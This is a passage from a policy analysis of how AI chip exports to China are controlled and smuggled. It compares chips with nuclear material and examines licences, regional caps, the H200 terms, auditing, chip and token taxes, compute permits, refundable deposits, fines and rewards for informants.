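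Authorities can use air samples to measure total emissions of a refrigerant without seeing any of the trades, but air samples can't show how much compute the world is using. Countries had reported almost no production of CFC-11, a gas used in refrigeration and insulating foam, since 2010. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported from air samples that emissions had been rising since about 2012. Other scientists traced around half of the increase to eastern China, and the Chinese authorities began a crackdown. Global emissions fell by about a quarter between 2018 and 2019.

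Firearms most resemble chips in how they reach forbidden buyers, often through someone who buys legally and resells. In 1993 Virginia limited most people to buying one handgun a month. Douglas Weil and Rebecca Knox studied guns that police in five north-eastern states had recovered and traced to dealers in the south-east. They found in 1996 that the odds that the dealer was in Virginia were 66 per cent lower for guns bought after the law than for those bought before it. The limit evidently made bulk buying in Virginia harder, even though the state could not see the resales. Some traffickers may have switched to dealers in neighbouring states, so total trafficking probably fell by less.

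### Where the uranium analogy fails

Hendrycks and colleagues make the strongest version of the comparison by proposing that governments treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, with a licence for each sale, notification of each resale and inspections to check that the chips are at their recorded locations. They argue that both goods are hard to make, and that the amount of compute largely determines what an AI system can do, much as the amount of fissile material influences a bomb's yield.

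A chip is closer to a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, than to the uranium itself. Sastry and colleagues make this point, noting that the chip does the processing and the data is what gets processed. Both machines can be used repeatedly, and their output can leave the building while they stay. An inspector who finds every chip in place therefore still doesn't know what the chips produced or for whom.

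The analogy between compute and nuclear material fails most seriously because a trained AI model is a file that can be copied. Anyone who copies it can skip the expensive training and run the model with far less compute, whereas someone who learns how a bomb works still needs uranium to build one. Sastry and colleagues accept that nuclear control has no obvious parallel to this, and conclude that, in addition to chip controls, developers need strong security for their models.

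Compute also has no natural threshold at which it becomes dangerous. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. A developer with half as many chips can often complete the same training run in about twice the time. Highly enriched uranium also has few civilian uses, while the chips that could train a dangerous model also run online shops and hospital software, so strict controls on chips would burden many more lawful users.

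Defenders of the analogy reply that chips are easier to control in at least one important respect, because fewer companies supply them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. Sastry and colleagues add that nuclear controls have been useful, though imperfect. North Korea built its arsenal partly through smuggling networks, but few other countries have acquired nuclear weapons and no terrorist has used one.

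*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history and offers a different defence of the analogy. Hatz argues that most uses of it do not require AI and nuclear technology to be alike. Nuclear history supplies concepts such as deterrence, provides warnings about what fails, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Hatz is responding to critics who object that AI is a general-purpose technology, that private companies lead its development, and that governments disagree about its dangers.

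That is a good reason to study nuclear history, but not to copy nuclear controls directly. The part that transfers best is recording who makes each chip, who receives it and what becomes of it. Nuclear inspectors can check their records by weighing and measuring the material. For rented compute, the nearest equivalent to those measurements is the cloud provider's billing records.

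## Can controls at the first sale hold when buyers can resell?

A company that wants to export a controlled AI chip must apply to BIS for a licence. The application names the buyer, the final user and the number of chips, and BIS can attach conditions to an approval. BIS also announces how it will judge each kind of application. Applicants should expect a refusal under a presumption of denial and a licence under a presumption of approval. Under case-by-case review, BIS weighs each sale separately.

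US law also applies after the first sale, so a foreign owner may need a new licence to re-export a chip or transfer it to someone else in the same country. BIS enforces these rules. In January 2026, a European company paid $1.5 million to settle a case about chipmaking items that its Chinese subsidiary had transferred to a blacklisted factory, according to Morrison Foerster. That company had an established business to protect, whereas a small reseller can close and start again under another name.

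### What a seller has to know

Nvidia and the server builders are responsible for what resellers do with their chips only if they have "knowledge" that a reseller intends to divert them. Avellar and Grunewald explain that BIS interprets this word broadly. A seller must inquire when a transaction raises what BIS calls red flags, and may not "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use the chips.

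A seller has to ask questions when something looks wrong. Without that duty, it would be safest asking none. But it doesn't have to track chips after selling them to a customer that looks ordinary, so a convincing front company protects the seller as well as the smuggler. Intermediaries also protect the seller. If Nvidia sells to a distributor, which sells to a reseller, which sells to a front company, Nvidia may never see the warning signs in the last sale.

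In the case against ALX Solutions, the small California exporter, a supplier could have found one warning sign, but the government was better placed to notice two others. Morrison Foerster notes that the company was formed 20 days after BIS began requiring licences for the chips it allegedly exported, and a supplier could have found the formation date in a company register. The other two signs were that ALX allegedly classified the chips as low-technology goods in its export paperwork and that it failed a BIS check in Singapore.

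Foreign resellers are also liable, because US export law still applies to controlled goods after they leave the country. BIS can impose civil penalties on them without another government's consent, but a criminal case usually requires an arrest and extradition. CNAS suggests that BIS use its existing powers to require owners to report every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip, which would make resales easier to trace. Smugglers would not file these reports, but if a chip turned up in Shenzhen, BIS would know the last reported owner, who would have to explain where the chip went.

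### The AI Diffusion Rule's country caps

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited chip quantities as well as screening buyers. According to *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, most countries outside a group of close allies would each have received 790 million TPP of chips for 2025 to 2027. BIS would have presumed approval up to that amount and denial above it. Countries under a US arms embargo would have faced a presumption of denial for any quantity.

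At 16,000 TPP each, the allocation comes to about 49,000 H100s. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls* puts it at 50,000 and adds that a country could double its quota through an agreement with the US government. Because TPP measures performance, the same allocation would have covered only about 20,000 of the more powerful B200s. The cap did not apply to companies with special pre-approval from BIS. The 136,000 GPUs that Megaspeed reportedly imported in under three years would have used up one country's allocation almost three times over, even if all of them had been H100s.

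Nobody knows how well these caps would have worked, because BIS never enforced them and has since rescinded the rule. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS worried the rule would hinder American innovation and complicate relations with partner countries.

### Capping a region or capping each buyer

Resale inside a region cannot add chips to it, so a limit on total exports to the region still works when limits on individual buyers fail. If ten companies may each buy 10,000 chips, and one of them sets up 30 more companies, each with its own allowance, the buyer limits allow 400,000 chips into the region instead of 100,000.

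| Rule | Chips shipped to 10 buyers | Chips shipped to 40 buyers |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 per buyer | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| 10,000 per buyer and 100,000 for the region | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 100,000 for the region, no limit per buyer | 100,000 | 100,000 |

In every case in the table, one company could hold all the chips after resale, but the regional cap still limits that company to 100,000 chips. To enforce the cap, a regulator has to add up what every exporter ships to the region. It doesn't have to keep a running balance for every holder, as it would under individual caps.

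A regional cap must count small orders too. If orders of up to 1,000 chips were exempt, 200 front companies could bring in 200,000 chips, none of which would count toward the cap.

The region's borders matter just as much. The Diffusion Rule capped each country separately, so hidden trade between countries would have weakened it, just as hidden trade between companies weakens caps on individual companies. If ten countries had each bought 49,000 H100s, resale could have put all 490,000 in one of them. Smugglers could also have brought in chips from an ally that had no cap.

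The number of chips smuggled past a cap depends on how much smuggling costs. Suppose a region would buy 300,000 chips at the world price of $30,000, and 10,000 fewer for each $1,000 the price rises. A cap of 100,000 chips would raise the regional price to $50,000. If smuggling a chip costs $10,000, including expected losses from seizures and fines, smugglers would keep bringing in chips until the price fell to $40,000. The region would then hold 200,000 chips, half of them smuggled.

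| Regional cap | Total if smuggling costs $10,000 a chip | Smuggled part of that total | Total if smuggling costs $25,000 a chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 200,000 | 150,000 | 50,000 |
| 100,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 150,000 | 200,000 | 50,000 | 150,000 |
| 250,000 | 250,000 | 0 | 250,000 |

Tightening the cap from 150,000 to 50,000 cuts the region's total compute by two-thirds when smuggling is expensive, but does not reduce it at all when smuggling is cheap, because smugglers replace every chip the government removes. A cap therefore has to be judged together with its enforcement at the border.

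The example also gives a reason to license some sales. If smuggling is cheap, raising the cap from 50,000 to 150,000 replaces smuggled chips with recorded ones and leaves the total unchanged. Real markets probably lie between these extremes, since smuggling likely costs more per chip as volumes grow. Licensed chips may also be a poor substitute for smuggled ones, because the H200s that the United States has licensed for China are a generation older than the Blackwell chips smugglers have been moving.

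### The H200 licence terms

The January 2026 terms for China combine a regional cap with conditions on individual buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. An exporter can get case-by-case review if it certifies, among other things, that:

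- shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50 per cent of the amount shipped to US customers for use in the United States;
- the exports will not delay American orders or take manufacturing capacity away from American customers;
- the buyer will screen its own customers to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely; and
- an independent American laboratory will test the chips before they leave the United States.

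The exporter must also list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other countries. Separately, the US government takes a 25 per cent payment on the sales.

The 50 per cent cap is the easiest of these terms to enforce, because it depends mainly on the exporter's sales records. If Nvidia has shipped two million H200s to American customers, it may send up to one million to China, however often the Chinese buyers resell them. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, cite an estimate that the policy would allow Chinese companies to buy just under a million H200s. That is more than twice the number of comparable chips Tang and Tran expected Chinese factories to make in 2026.

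However, the cap depends on sales inside the United States, and those chips can also be smuggled. If a front company in Texas buys 2,000 H200s, supposedly for use there, the exporter may count them towards its American total, which raises China's lawful allowance by 1,000. If the front company then smuggles its chips to China, China could receive 3,000 chips because of a sale that should have supplied none. The cap also applies to each product separately, so AMD's sales do not use up Nvidia's allowance.

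The laboratory test confirms that the chips are no more powerful than the licence permits. The laboratory chooses a sample from each batch and must have no financial interest in the deal. But its work ends before export, so it can't show who uses the chips in China.

The formal limits on resale are strict. *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, notes that BIS kept the presumption of denial for re-exports, exports from abroad and transfers within China. Alibaba would therefore need a licence to pass its H200s to another Chinese company, and should expect a refusal. Tang and Tran think these conditions will be hard to enforce once the chips are in China, where American investigators have little power. Companies can move chips after import or hide the real user behind a shell company, and civilian and military work often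 overlap. Tang and Tran ask whether intelligence agencies are now better placed than BIS to check compliance.

Large technology companies have reasons to keep their chips, since they are short of compute and could lose future licences if a resale were discovered. But a small military laboratory can outbid them for a few chips, because even a high price per chip adds little to its spending. The Chinese procurement records that C4ADS examined involved only 56 restricted chips. When BIS decides how many chips to license, it should therefore assume that some will reach users in China whom it would have refused.

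### Approved and delivered chips

BIS approved the sale of 879,868 AI chips to Chinese buyers between December 2025 and May 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the figure in November, and The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that companies had asked for 3.4 million. If all the approved chips were H200s or the somewhat faster MI325X, they amount to at least 880,000 H100-equivalents, more than Epoch AI's median estimate of all the compute smuggled to China by the end of 2025.

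BIS also capped purchases by each approved company at 75,000 chips, whether bought directly or through intermediaries, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026). Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* (2026) reports that Alibaba received approval for 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it wanted, while Tencent received approval for all 150,000 it requested. Tencent's total could exceed 75,000 because Nvidia had permission to ship that many to Tencent and AMD had permission to ship a similar number to a Tencent subsidiary, Orient Power Holdings, according to Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026).

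Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD together received approval for 272,000 chips, or 31 per cent of the total. All four are now on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged military links, although only Tencent was formally on it when BIS approved the sales. The list matters less if buyers can resell, because refusing those four companies would not have kept the chips away from them, whereas approving fewer chips overall would have.

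Far fewer chips have reached Chinese users than the US has approved. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that Nvidia had delivered none by May, and that the head of BIS described shipments in July as very few. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia announced in November that it had stopped shipping, without giving a reason, after selling China $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products in the quarter to 25 October.

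No one has published the number of chips delivered, but the revenue allows a rough estimate. If each chip cost $30,000, $2.4 billion would pay for about 80,000, or 9 per cent of the approved total. Nvidia made smaller sales in the previous quarter, and AMD's deliveries are unknown. About 600,000 more H200s were in Hong Kong in November, waiting for permission to enter mainland China. At the same price they would be worth $18 billion, so Nvidia had evidently not yet booked most of them as sales.

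Beijing held up deliveries of these chips. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* describes how China's National Development and Reform Commission, its main economic planning agency, approves each purchase individually. The commission let companies bring only about 10,000 chips each to the mainland and directed the rest to Hong Kong, which lacks the data-centre power to run them. Nvidia's shipments never came close to the American cap, so the small number of deliveries is no evidence that the cap works.

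### Checks, auditors and the BIS budget

BIS had $191 million in 2025 to control all dual-use exports, including AI chips. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made $140 million in profit from three reported schemes, while BIS had about $55 million a year for enforcement. Congress has since raised the bureau's 2026 budget by 23 per cent, to roughly $235 million, and the administration has requested $450 million for 2027. Morrison Foerster notes that Congress set aside several million dollars specifically for semiconductor enforcement; $5 million would buy about 18 servers at the price in the Earthmade indictment.

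Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even $450 million would be enough, so they favour checks that private companies can carry out. They rate each method on how hard it is to evade, using their own judgement rather than tests.

Enhanced ownership checks receive a medium rating. In high-risk cases, the exporter would identify the buyer's parent companies, shareholders and directors, compare them with government blacklists, and search a commercial database for hidden links. Such a check could have connected Novagate to Megaspeed. It would probably have been less useful in the Supermicro case, where prosecutors allege that insiders helped a real company order servers for someone else. An ownership check also doesn't show what an approved buyer does a year later.

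Document tracing gets a low rating. An auditor would pick a random sample of chips and compare the licence with the invoice, the waybill and the warehouse's receiving log. Random sampling keeps the cost down and can work well if the documents are genuine. If a smuggler diverts 2 per cent of an exporter's shipments, a sample of 100 shipments has an 87 per cent chance (1 − 0.98^100) of including at least one of them. But if the smuggler forges four in five sets of papers well enough to pass, the chance of exposing the scheme falls to 33 per cent. A larger sample would raise that chance, but only by catching more of the badly forged papers.

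Accredited private auditors could check whether exporters had carried out their ownership checks. BIS has no accreditation system yet, but under Avellar and Grunewald's proposal it would approve a list of auditors and require a report on any customer that bought more than a set number of chips within a year. BIS software would compare these reports with licences and shipping records, and flag large customers for whom no report existed. Otherwise, an exporter could avoid an audit by not disclosing that a customer had crossed the threshold. The software should also add up each customer's purchases from different exporters, or a buyer could stay below the threshold with each one.

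Exporters can afford far more auditing than BIS can. The chips that BIS approved for China would be worth about $26 billion at $30,000 each. A 0.1 per cent fee on that value would raise $26 million, almost half of the enforcement budget that CNAS cited.

However, an auditor who depends on the exporter for future work, like the "friendly" auditor alleged in the Supermicro case, has a reason to overlook problems. The H200 rule already bars testing laboratories from having a financial interest in a sale, and BIS could hold auditors to the same standard. It could also assign auditors to exporters, pay them from a common fund, and repeat a few of their audits. BIS would then need only enough staff to supervise the auditors, not to inspect every customer.

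### The cost of lost sales

Chipmakers object that controls reduce their sales and help their Chinese competitors. The Korea Times quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying in 2025 that China's $50 billion AI market was "effectively closed to U.S. industry". He argues that selling American chips to China would keep its developers dependent on American technology, while a ban forces Chinese chipmakers to improve. The US government made a similar case for the H200 licences. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), the head of the bureau said that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology industry.

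Controls put a large amount of Nvidia's revenue at risk, but while demand exceeds supply, Nvidia can sell the chips it cannot send to China to other customers. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the November 2026 rules on remote access, which also added licences for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. Nvidia's then interim chief executive, Colette Kress, expected no effect on total revenue because so many other customers were waiting for chips. Lost revenue will be a stronger objection to controls if supply catches up.

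Compliance costs are proportionally higher for small orders. A $5,000 background check adds 0.05 per cent to the cost of a $10 million order, but nearly 2 per cent to the price of a single $280,000 server. Small resellers and their customers would be affected most, but if a regulator exempted them, buyers could easily avoid the check by splitting their orders.

The claim that controls strengthen Chinese chipmakers is harder to judge. Feith (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. He gave export controls much of the credit. Huawei's chips also seem to be in short supply. According to a leaked transcript that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek has not confirmed, its founder wanted 200,000 of them and received 16,000. A ban could still speed up Chinese chipmaking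 in the long run. But more American licences would not remove the protection Beijing already gives its chipmakers by restricting H200 imports and, according to Tang and Tran, by making some companies buy Chinese chips as a condition of importing American ones.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) objects instead that the grey market is growing faster than regulators' capacity to contain it, and that DeepSeek has built strong models by using compute more efficiently. It gives no measurements to support the claim about growth. It accepts that export controls limit the compute available to Chinese companies, which is all a cap on total exports can be expected to do.

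## Can prices, deposits and penalties work where identity checks fail?

An export licence requires a buyer to identify itself, and a front company can lie. Under a tax or deposit, every buyer pays the same amount, so a false name gives no advantage at the time of sale. Governments can also act after the sale by fining diverters, rewarding people who expose them, or making chipmakers pay when their chips reach prohibited users.

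### Taxing chips at the factory gate

A government can tax a chip's first sale when later resales are hidden, because it collects the tax before they happen. If a chipmaker sells an H100 for $30,000 and owes a $6,000 tax on the sale, the government keeps the $6,000 even if the chip is then secretly transferred ten times.

But a hospital and a weapons laboratory pay the same $6,000 tax, and it doesn't remove the reason to smuggle. If smugglers compete, the tax adds about $6,000 to both the price their front companies pay and the price they charge in China, so the gap between the two stays about the same.

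Chips sold before the tax began would escape it, and their owners would gain as new chips became more expensive. That advantage would fade within a few years as the old chips became outdated. Buyers might also switch to consumer chips if those were untaxed. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that these would be a poor substitute, because delays and memory limits make hundreds of small chips much less useful together than you would expect from their combined speed.

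*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harm, to distribute its costs and gains, and to fund oversight. A chip tax suits the third purpose best because it can raise money without distinguishing between users. A $50 tax on each of ten million H100-equivalents, about half of what the leading designers had sold by the end of 2025, would raise $500 million. That is more than the administration requested for BIS in 2027.

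Faivre and Cen point out that tax offices already know how to assess, collect and audit. The US Senate can also pass major tax laws with a simple majority, while other bills would need more votes. But Faivre and Cen call taxation a blunt instrument and warn that companies may move their computing to places with lower taxes. Taxing every chip at the factory would avoid this problem, which would remain if one country taxed only its own buyers.

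### The American levy on H200 sales

The United States already taxes one group of chip sales. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China, including Nvidia's H20. In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales and set the government's share at 25 per cent.

The US constitution forbids taxes on exports, so since January 2026 the government has taxed chip sales to China through an import duty. Chips made in Taiwan have to pass through an American laboratory before they can go to China, and they incur the 25 per cent duty when they enter the United States. The duty on Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October would have been at most about $600 million, roughly three times BIS's budget for 2025.

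The levy could backfire as a security measure because it raises the price of lawful chips for Chinese buyers but not the price of smuggled ones. If Nvidia passed on the whole duty, a $30,000 chip would cost $37,500. In the earlier example of competing smugglers, a restricted buyer could get a smuggled chip for $33,000 if the authorities seized none, or about $40,000 if they seized 5 per cent and fined the smuggler $100,000 for each. The levy would therefore push buyers towards smugglers when enforcement was weak. Nvidia could prevent this by absorbing the duty, and some buyers would pay extra for a warranty and a lawful invoice.

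### Taxing electricity or tokens

A government can tax the use of chips instead of their sale. Virginia has approved what Faivre and Cen describe as apparently the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. An electricity meter gives the same reading whether the chips behind it are lawful, smuggled or rented out, so hidden trades inside the state don't reduce the tax bill, although moving the chips to another state does.

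Such taxes are small compared with the price of a chip. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) discusses a proposed tax of 5.2 US cents per kilowatt-hour and criticises it for penalising data centres that run on clean power. At that rate, the tax on an H100 that drew 1.5 kilowatts all year would be about $680, a little over 2 per cent of the chip's price. That would hardly deter anyone willing to pay a smuggler twice the normal price.

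A token tax applies to the output of AI models. Tokens are the short pieces of text that language models read and write, and providers already bill by the token. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a surcharge at the point of sale, so a customer might pay 10 cents of tax on $1 of tokens. The company running the chips would check the count by first testing the model from outside. If that failed, it would apply a standard rate based on average use, and only after that would it inspect the model's inner workings. The tax would go to the country where the customer was, even if the chips were elsewhere.

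A token tax can reach rented compute, which a chip register would miss, because the cloud provider does the checking. But a company that runs its own model on its own chips may sell no tokens, and Irwin and colleagues list self-hosted models as an unsolved problem. Training a model doesn't involve selling tokens either. Irwin and colleagues would also exempt businesses that use AI to produce something else, to avoid taxing the same service twice. That exemption would give consumers a reason to buy through a company, much as the cheap offer to start-ups gave large companies a reason to create start-ups.

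Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax to replace lost income-tax revenue, so its inability to stop a military laboratory doesn't count against it. In their survey *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) doubt that token taxes would achieve even the economic aim for long. In their model, the share of income that goes to AI software eventually shrinks towards zero because chips and robots become the scarce inputs. A token tax would then lose its value, unlike a tax on hardware.

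### Permits for new compute

A regulator that cares about the total amount of compute can set the quantity and let the market set the price. The main proposal of this kind is in "Plan A" by Thomas Larsen and colleagues, a scenario that AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends rather than predicts. In the scenario, the United States, China and other countries agree to slow AI development and delay superintelligence until 2040. As part of the deal, they cap the production of chips and robots.

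Under a plan quoted by Growiec and colleagues, companies would have to buy a permit before building compute. Governments would sell the permits "to the highest bidder", let companies trade them freely, and share the revenue among citizens. Growiec and colleagues compare the scheme to a hardware tax that funds a basic income, but think it would be harder to evade because companies pay before they build anything. A government would only have to match each new chip with a permit at the factory, since resale cannot increase the total number of chips.

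According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely favourable review, the cap would still let production quadruple every year, and the American cap in 2032 would be 5 billion H100-equivalents. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used for frontier AI has been doubling every six months, which also means quadrupling every year. The cap might therefore change little until growth sped up. In the scenario, growth does speed up, and permits become the main cost of expansion, at around $200,000 per robot.

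Permits would be hard to divide between countries. The reviewer sees no obvious formula for robots, because a limit per person would reduce China's lead over the United States, while the United States would object to a limit based on how many each country already had. The same dispute could arise over chips, with the two countries' positions reversed.

Permits don't keep compute away from a dangerous buyer who can outbid everyone else. Larsen and colleagues rely on monitoring to do that, and confine AI-run industry to special economic zones with inspections like those at data centres. In one branch of their scenario, a secret project has about 500,000 of the world's roughly 200 million H100-equivalents, or 0.25%. Epoch AI's median estimate of the compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is already larger than that project's stock. The smuggled chips are presumably spread among many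 owners, so the estimate suggests how much compute can go missing, but it isn't evidence of such a project.

Other permit schemes cover the use of compute and need much more information. Bornstein and Bedi want to reward efficient AI, partly to cut emissions and partly to help small companies compete. They describe grandfathering, a common way to hand out free permits, in which each company receives permits for a fraction γ of its past use. If γ is 0.9, a company that reports 10^26 FLOP gets permits for 9 × 10^25 FLOP. Companies would want to exaggerate their use before the scheme began and hide it afterwards, so the regulator would need accurate figures for both periods.

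The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) suggests weighting compute permits by risk. Developers of high-stakes models would need fewer permits per unit of compute if independent evaluators judged their safeguards strong, and more if weak. The aim is to charge dangerous users more, which a uniform tax can't do.

Hidden trade could undo the weighting. Suppose a training run normally needs permits worth $1 million, but a developer with strong safeguards pays half that and one with weak safeguards pays double. The careful developer could secretly run the careless one's training under its own name, pay $500,000 for permits and charge $1 million. The careful developer would make $500,000, and the careless one would save $1 million. To stop this, evaluators would have to assess the model in each run, not just the company that claims to be running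 it.

### A deposit on every chip

Under a refundable deposit, a buyer pays extra for a chip and gets that money back by later proving that it still has the chip. Bottle deposits work in a similar way, and Bornstein and Bedi report that people in Michigan returned 95 per cent of bottles a year after the state introduced deposits. They suggest that AI developers could pay a deposit before training and recover it if the model proves efficient or causes no safety problems. Their proposals don't concern resale, but a deposit on chips could discourage it.

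A bottle deposit scheme works because anyone may return the bottle, but a chip deposit scheme has to refuse refunds for chips in Shenzhen, so the regulator still needs evidence of where a chip is and who has it. The owner has to supply that evidence, however, and only when claiming a refund. If Megaspeed had paid a $27,000 deposit on each of the 50,000 chips that seemed to be missing from its inventory, it would have had to produce them or lose $1.35 billion, and no investigator would have needed to prove where they went.

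The deposit has to exceed what a diverter stands to gain. Let p be the chip's normal price, r the price that a restricted buyer pays, k the cost of moving the chip secretly and D the deposit. A front company pays p + D, sells the chip for r and never recovers D. Diversion stops being profitable when:

D > r − p − k

According to Epoch AI, restricted chips can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price. If p is $30,000 and k is $3,000, the deposit must exceed $12,000 at the lower resale price and $27,000 at the higher one. These figures assume that nobody can fake the proof. If a smuggler can fake it with probability f, the smuggler's expected refund is fD, and the condition becomes (1 − f)D > r − p − k.

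| Chance that a false proof succeeds | Deposit needed if r = $45,000 | Deposit needed if r = $60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $12,000 | $27,000 |
| 25% | $16,000 | $36,000 |
| 50% | $24,000 | $54,000 |
| 80% | $60,000 | $135,000 |

If forgers could usually get the deposit refunded, it would have to be larger than the chip's price to deter illicit resale. The replica servers in the Supermicro case suggest that a regulator shouldn't pay refunds on the basis of a server's casing and labels alone. Owners would have to show working chips, preferably ones that could prove their identity with a secret key.

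The main advantage of a deposit over a fine is that the buyer pays the government before receiving the chip, so a front company can't avoid the penalty by going bankrupt. Unlike a seizure, the penalty also doesn't depend on anybody noticing the diversion.

Deposits would cost honest buyers money too. A company buying 10,000 chips with a $27,000 deposit on each would have $270 million tied up. If it could otherwise earn or save 8 per cent a year on that money, the deposits would cost it $21.6 million a year. Over four years that comes to $8,640 a chip, or 29 per cent of the purchase price. Interest paid on the deposits would reduce this cost, but a start-up might still struggle to find the cash.

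The regulator could also return the deposit in stages. If obsolescence shrinks the price gap at a continuous rate of 35 per cent a year, a gap of $30,000 falls to about $7,400 after four years, and the deposit needed falls to $4,400. An insurer could guarantee the deposit for a fee, so that the buyer didn't have to pay it in cash. The insurer would lose money on every diverted chip, so it would have a reason to investigate customers before covering them.

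The price gap can also widen after a sale. Epoch AI lists one case in which chips that cost $180 million resold for $230 million, and another in which chips that cost about $50 million resold for $103 million. As a share of the purchase price, a deposit large enough for the first case would have been far too small for the second. Tightening a chip ban might raise resale prices so much that the deposits already paid on millions of chips would no longer deter resale.

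A deposit scheme also needs rules for chips that break or are lawfully resold. An owner could recover the deposit on a broken chip by handing it in. In a lawful resale, the buyer could pay the seller for the right to the refund.

Deposits don't deter data centres from renting chips to restricted customers. A Malaysian data centre could rent all its chips to such a customer, show every chip to an inspector and collect its full refund. If deposits made smuggling unprofitable, some restricted customers would probably rent instead.

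### Fines and the chipmaker's liability

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 set the maximum civil penalty at $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, with later adjustments for inflation. For a large shipment of $30,000 chips, twice the value is $60,000 a chip. Suppose a smuggler makes $27,000 on each chip and the authorities discover a quarter of diversions (Epoch AI's median guess), but only after delivery. Even at the maximum penalty, the expected fine is $15,000 a chip, which leaves the smuggler an expected profit of $12,000 a chip.

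If a court also takes the $60,000 the smuggler received for the chip, the expected loss rises to $30,000 and smuggling is no longer profitable. A criminal conviction also carries up to 20 years in prison, which is a more serious threat to someone living in Texas than to a broker whom no country will extradite.

Chipmakers and server builders can pay fines that a front company can't. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay BIS $300 million over sales to Huawei worth about $1.1 billion. But Seagate had sold the drives to Huawei itself. When a customer resells a chip, the knowledge requirement usually protects the maker.

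Congress could make chipmakers pay a fixed sum for every chip that investigators find with a prohibited user, whether or not the maker knew about the diversion. Suppose the sum is $100,000 and investigators find a quarter of diverted chips. A customer with a 1 per cent chance of diverting its chips then adds $250 to the maker's expected cost per chip, and one with a 40 per cent chance adds $10,000. The maker would have good reason to ask why the second customer needed so many servers, and could refuse the order or demand a deposit of its own.

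This would put the decision with the company that sees the orders, visits the sites and hears from the sales staff. But a maker that can't tell its customers apart will spread the cost over all of them, which makes the liability another uniform tax. It might also stop selling to small, unfamiliar companies. A maker that has to pay for each diversion discovered has less reason to help investigators trace serial numbers, so the law would need to reduce the payment when the maker was the first to report a diversion. Liability might not deter insiders like those accused in the Supermicro case, though it would have given the company's other managers a stronger reason to stop them.

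### Paying informants

Large-scale smuggling requires people to repack servers, draw up leases and move money, and any of them could report it. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025, would set up a reward programme at BIS. As introduced, the bill would give informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines resulting from their information and protect them from retaliation by their employers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays the same share to people who report financial fraud, and has paid more than $2 billion since its programme began.

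If BIS collected a fine of twice the value of a $10 million shipment, the informant would get between $2 million and $6 million, probably many times the annual wage of a warehouse worker who had repacked the boxes. But a reward paid out of the fine is worth nothing if the smuggler has no money left. Paying informants a share of the value of any chips seized, or drawing rewards from a common fund, would avoid this.

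Rewards should work best against large schemes, because more people know about them. If each person who knows about a diversion has a 3 per cent chance of reporting it, a scheme with five such people has a 14 per cent chance of exposure and one with 20 has a 46 per cent chance. The two largest alleged cases account for most of the compute on Epoch AI's list, so exposing even a few such schemes early could prevent a lot of smuggling. A student carrying six chips may have no accomplice who could report him. BIS would also need staff to sort useful tips from false ones, some of which would come from competitors.

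An informant who sees a colleague moving serial numbers onto replica servers has enough to report, even without knowing who ends up with the chips. Workers in China would be harder to recruit, because reselling the chips is legal there and helping the American government could put them in danger.

### The H20 ban of April to July 2025

The government can also reduce demand for smuggled chips by allowing some legal sales. The best test so far came in April 2025, when the United States began requiring a licence for the H20, Nvidia's weaker chip for China. According to Epoch AI, China had bought almost $18 billion of H20s since their introduction in 2024, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s. The United States lifted the restriction in July.

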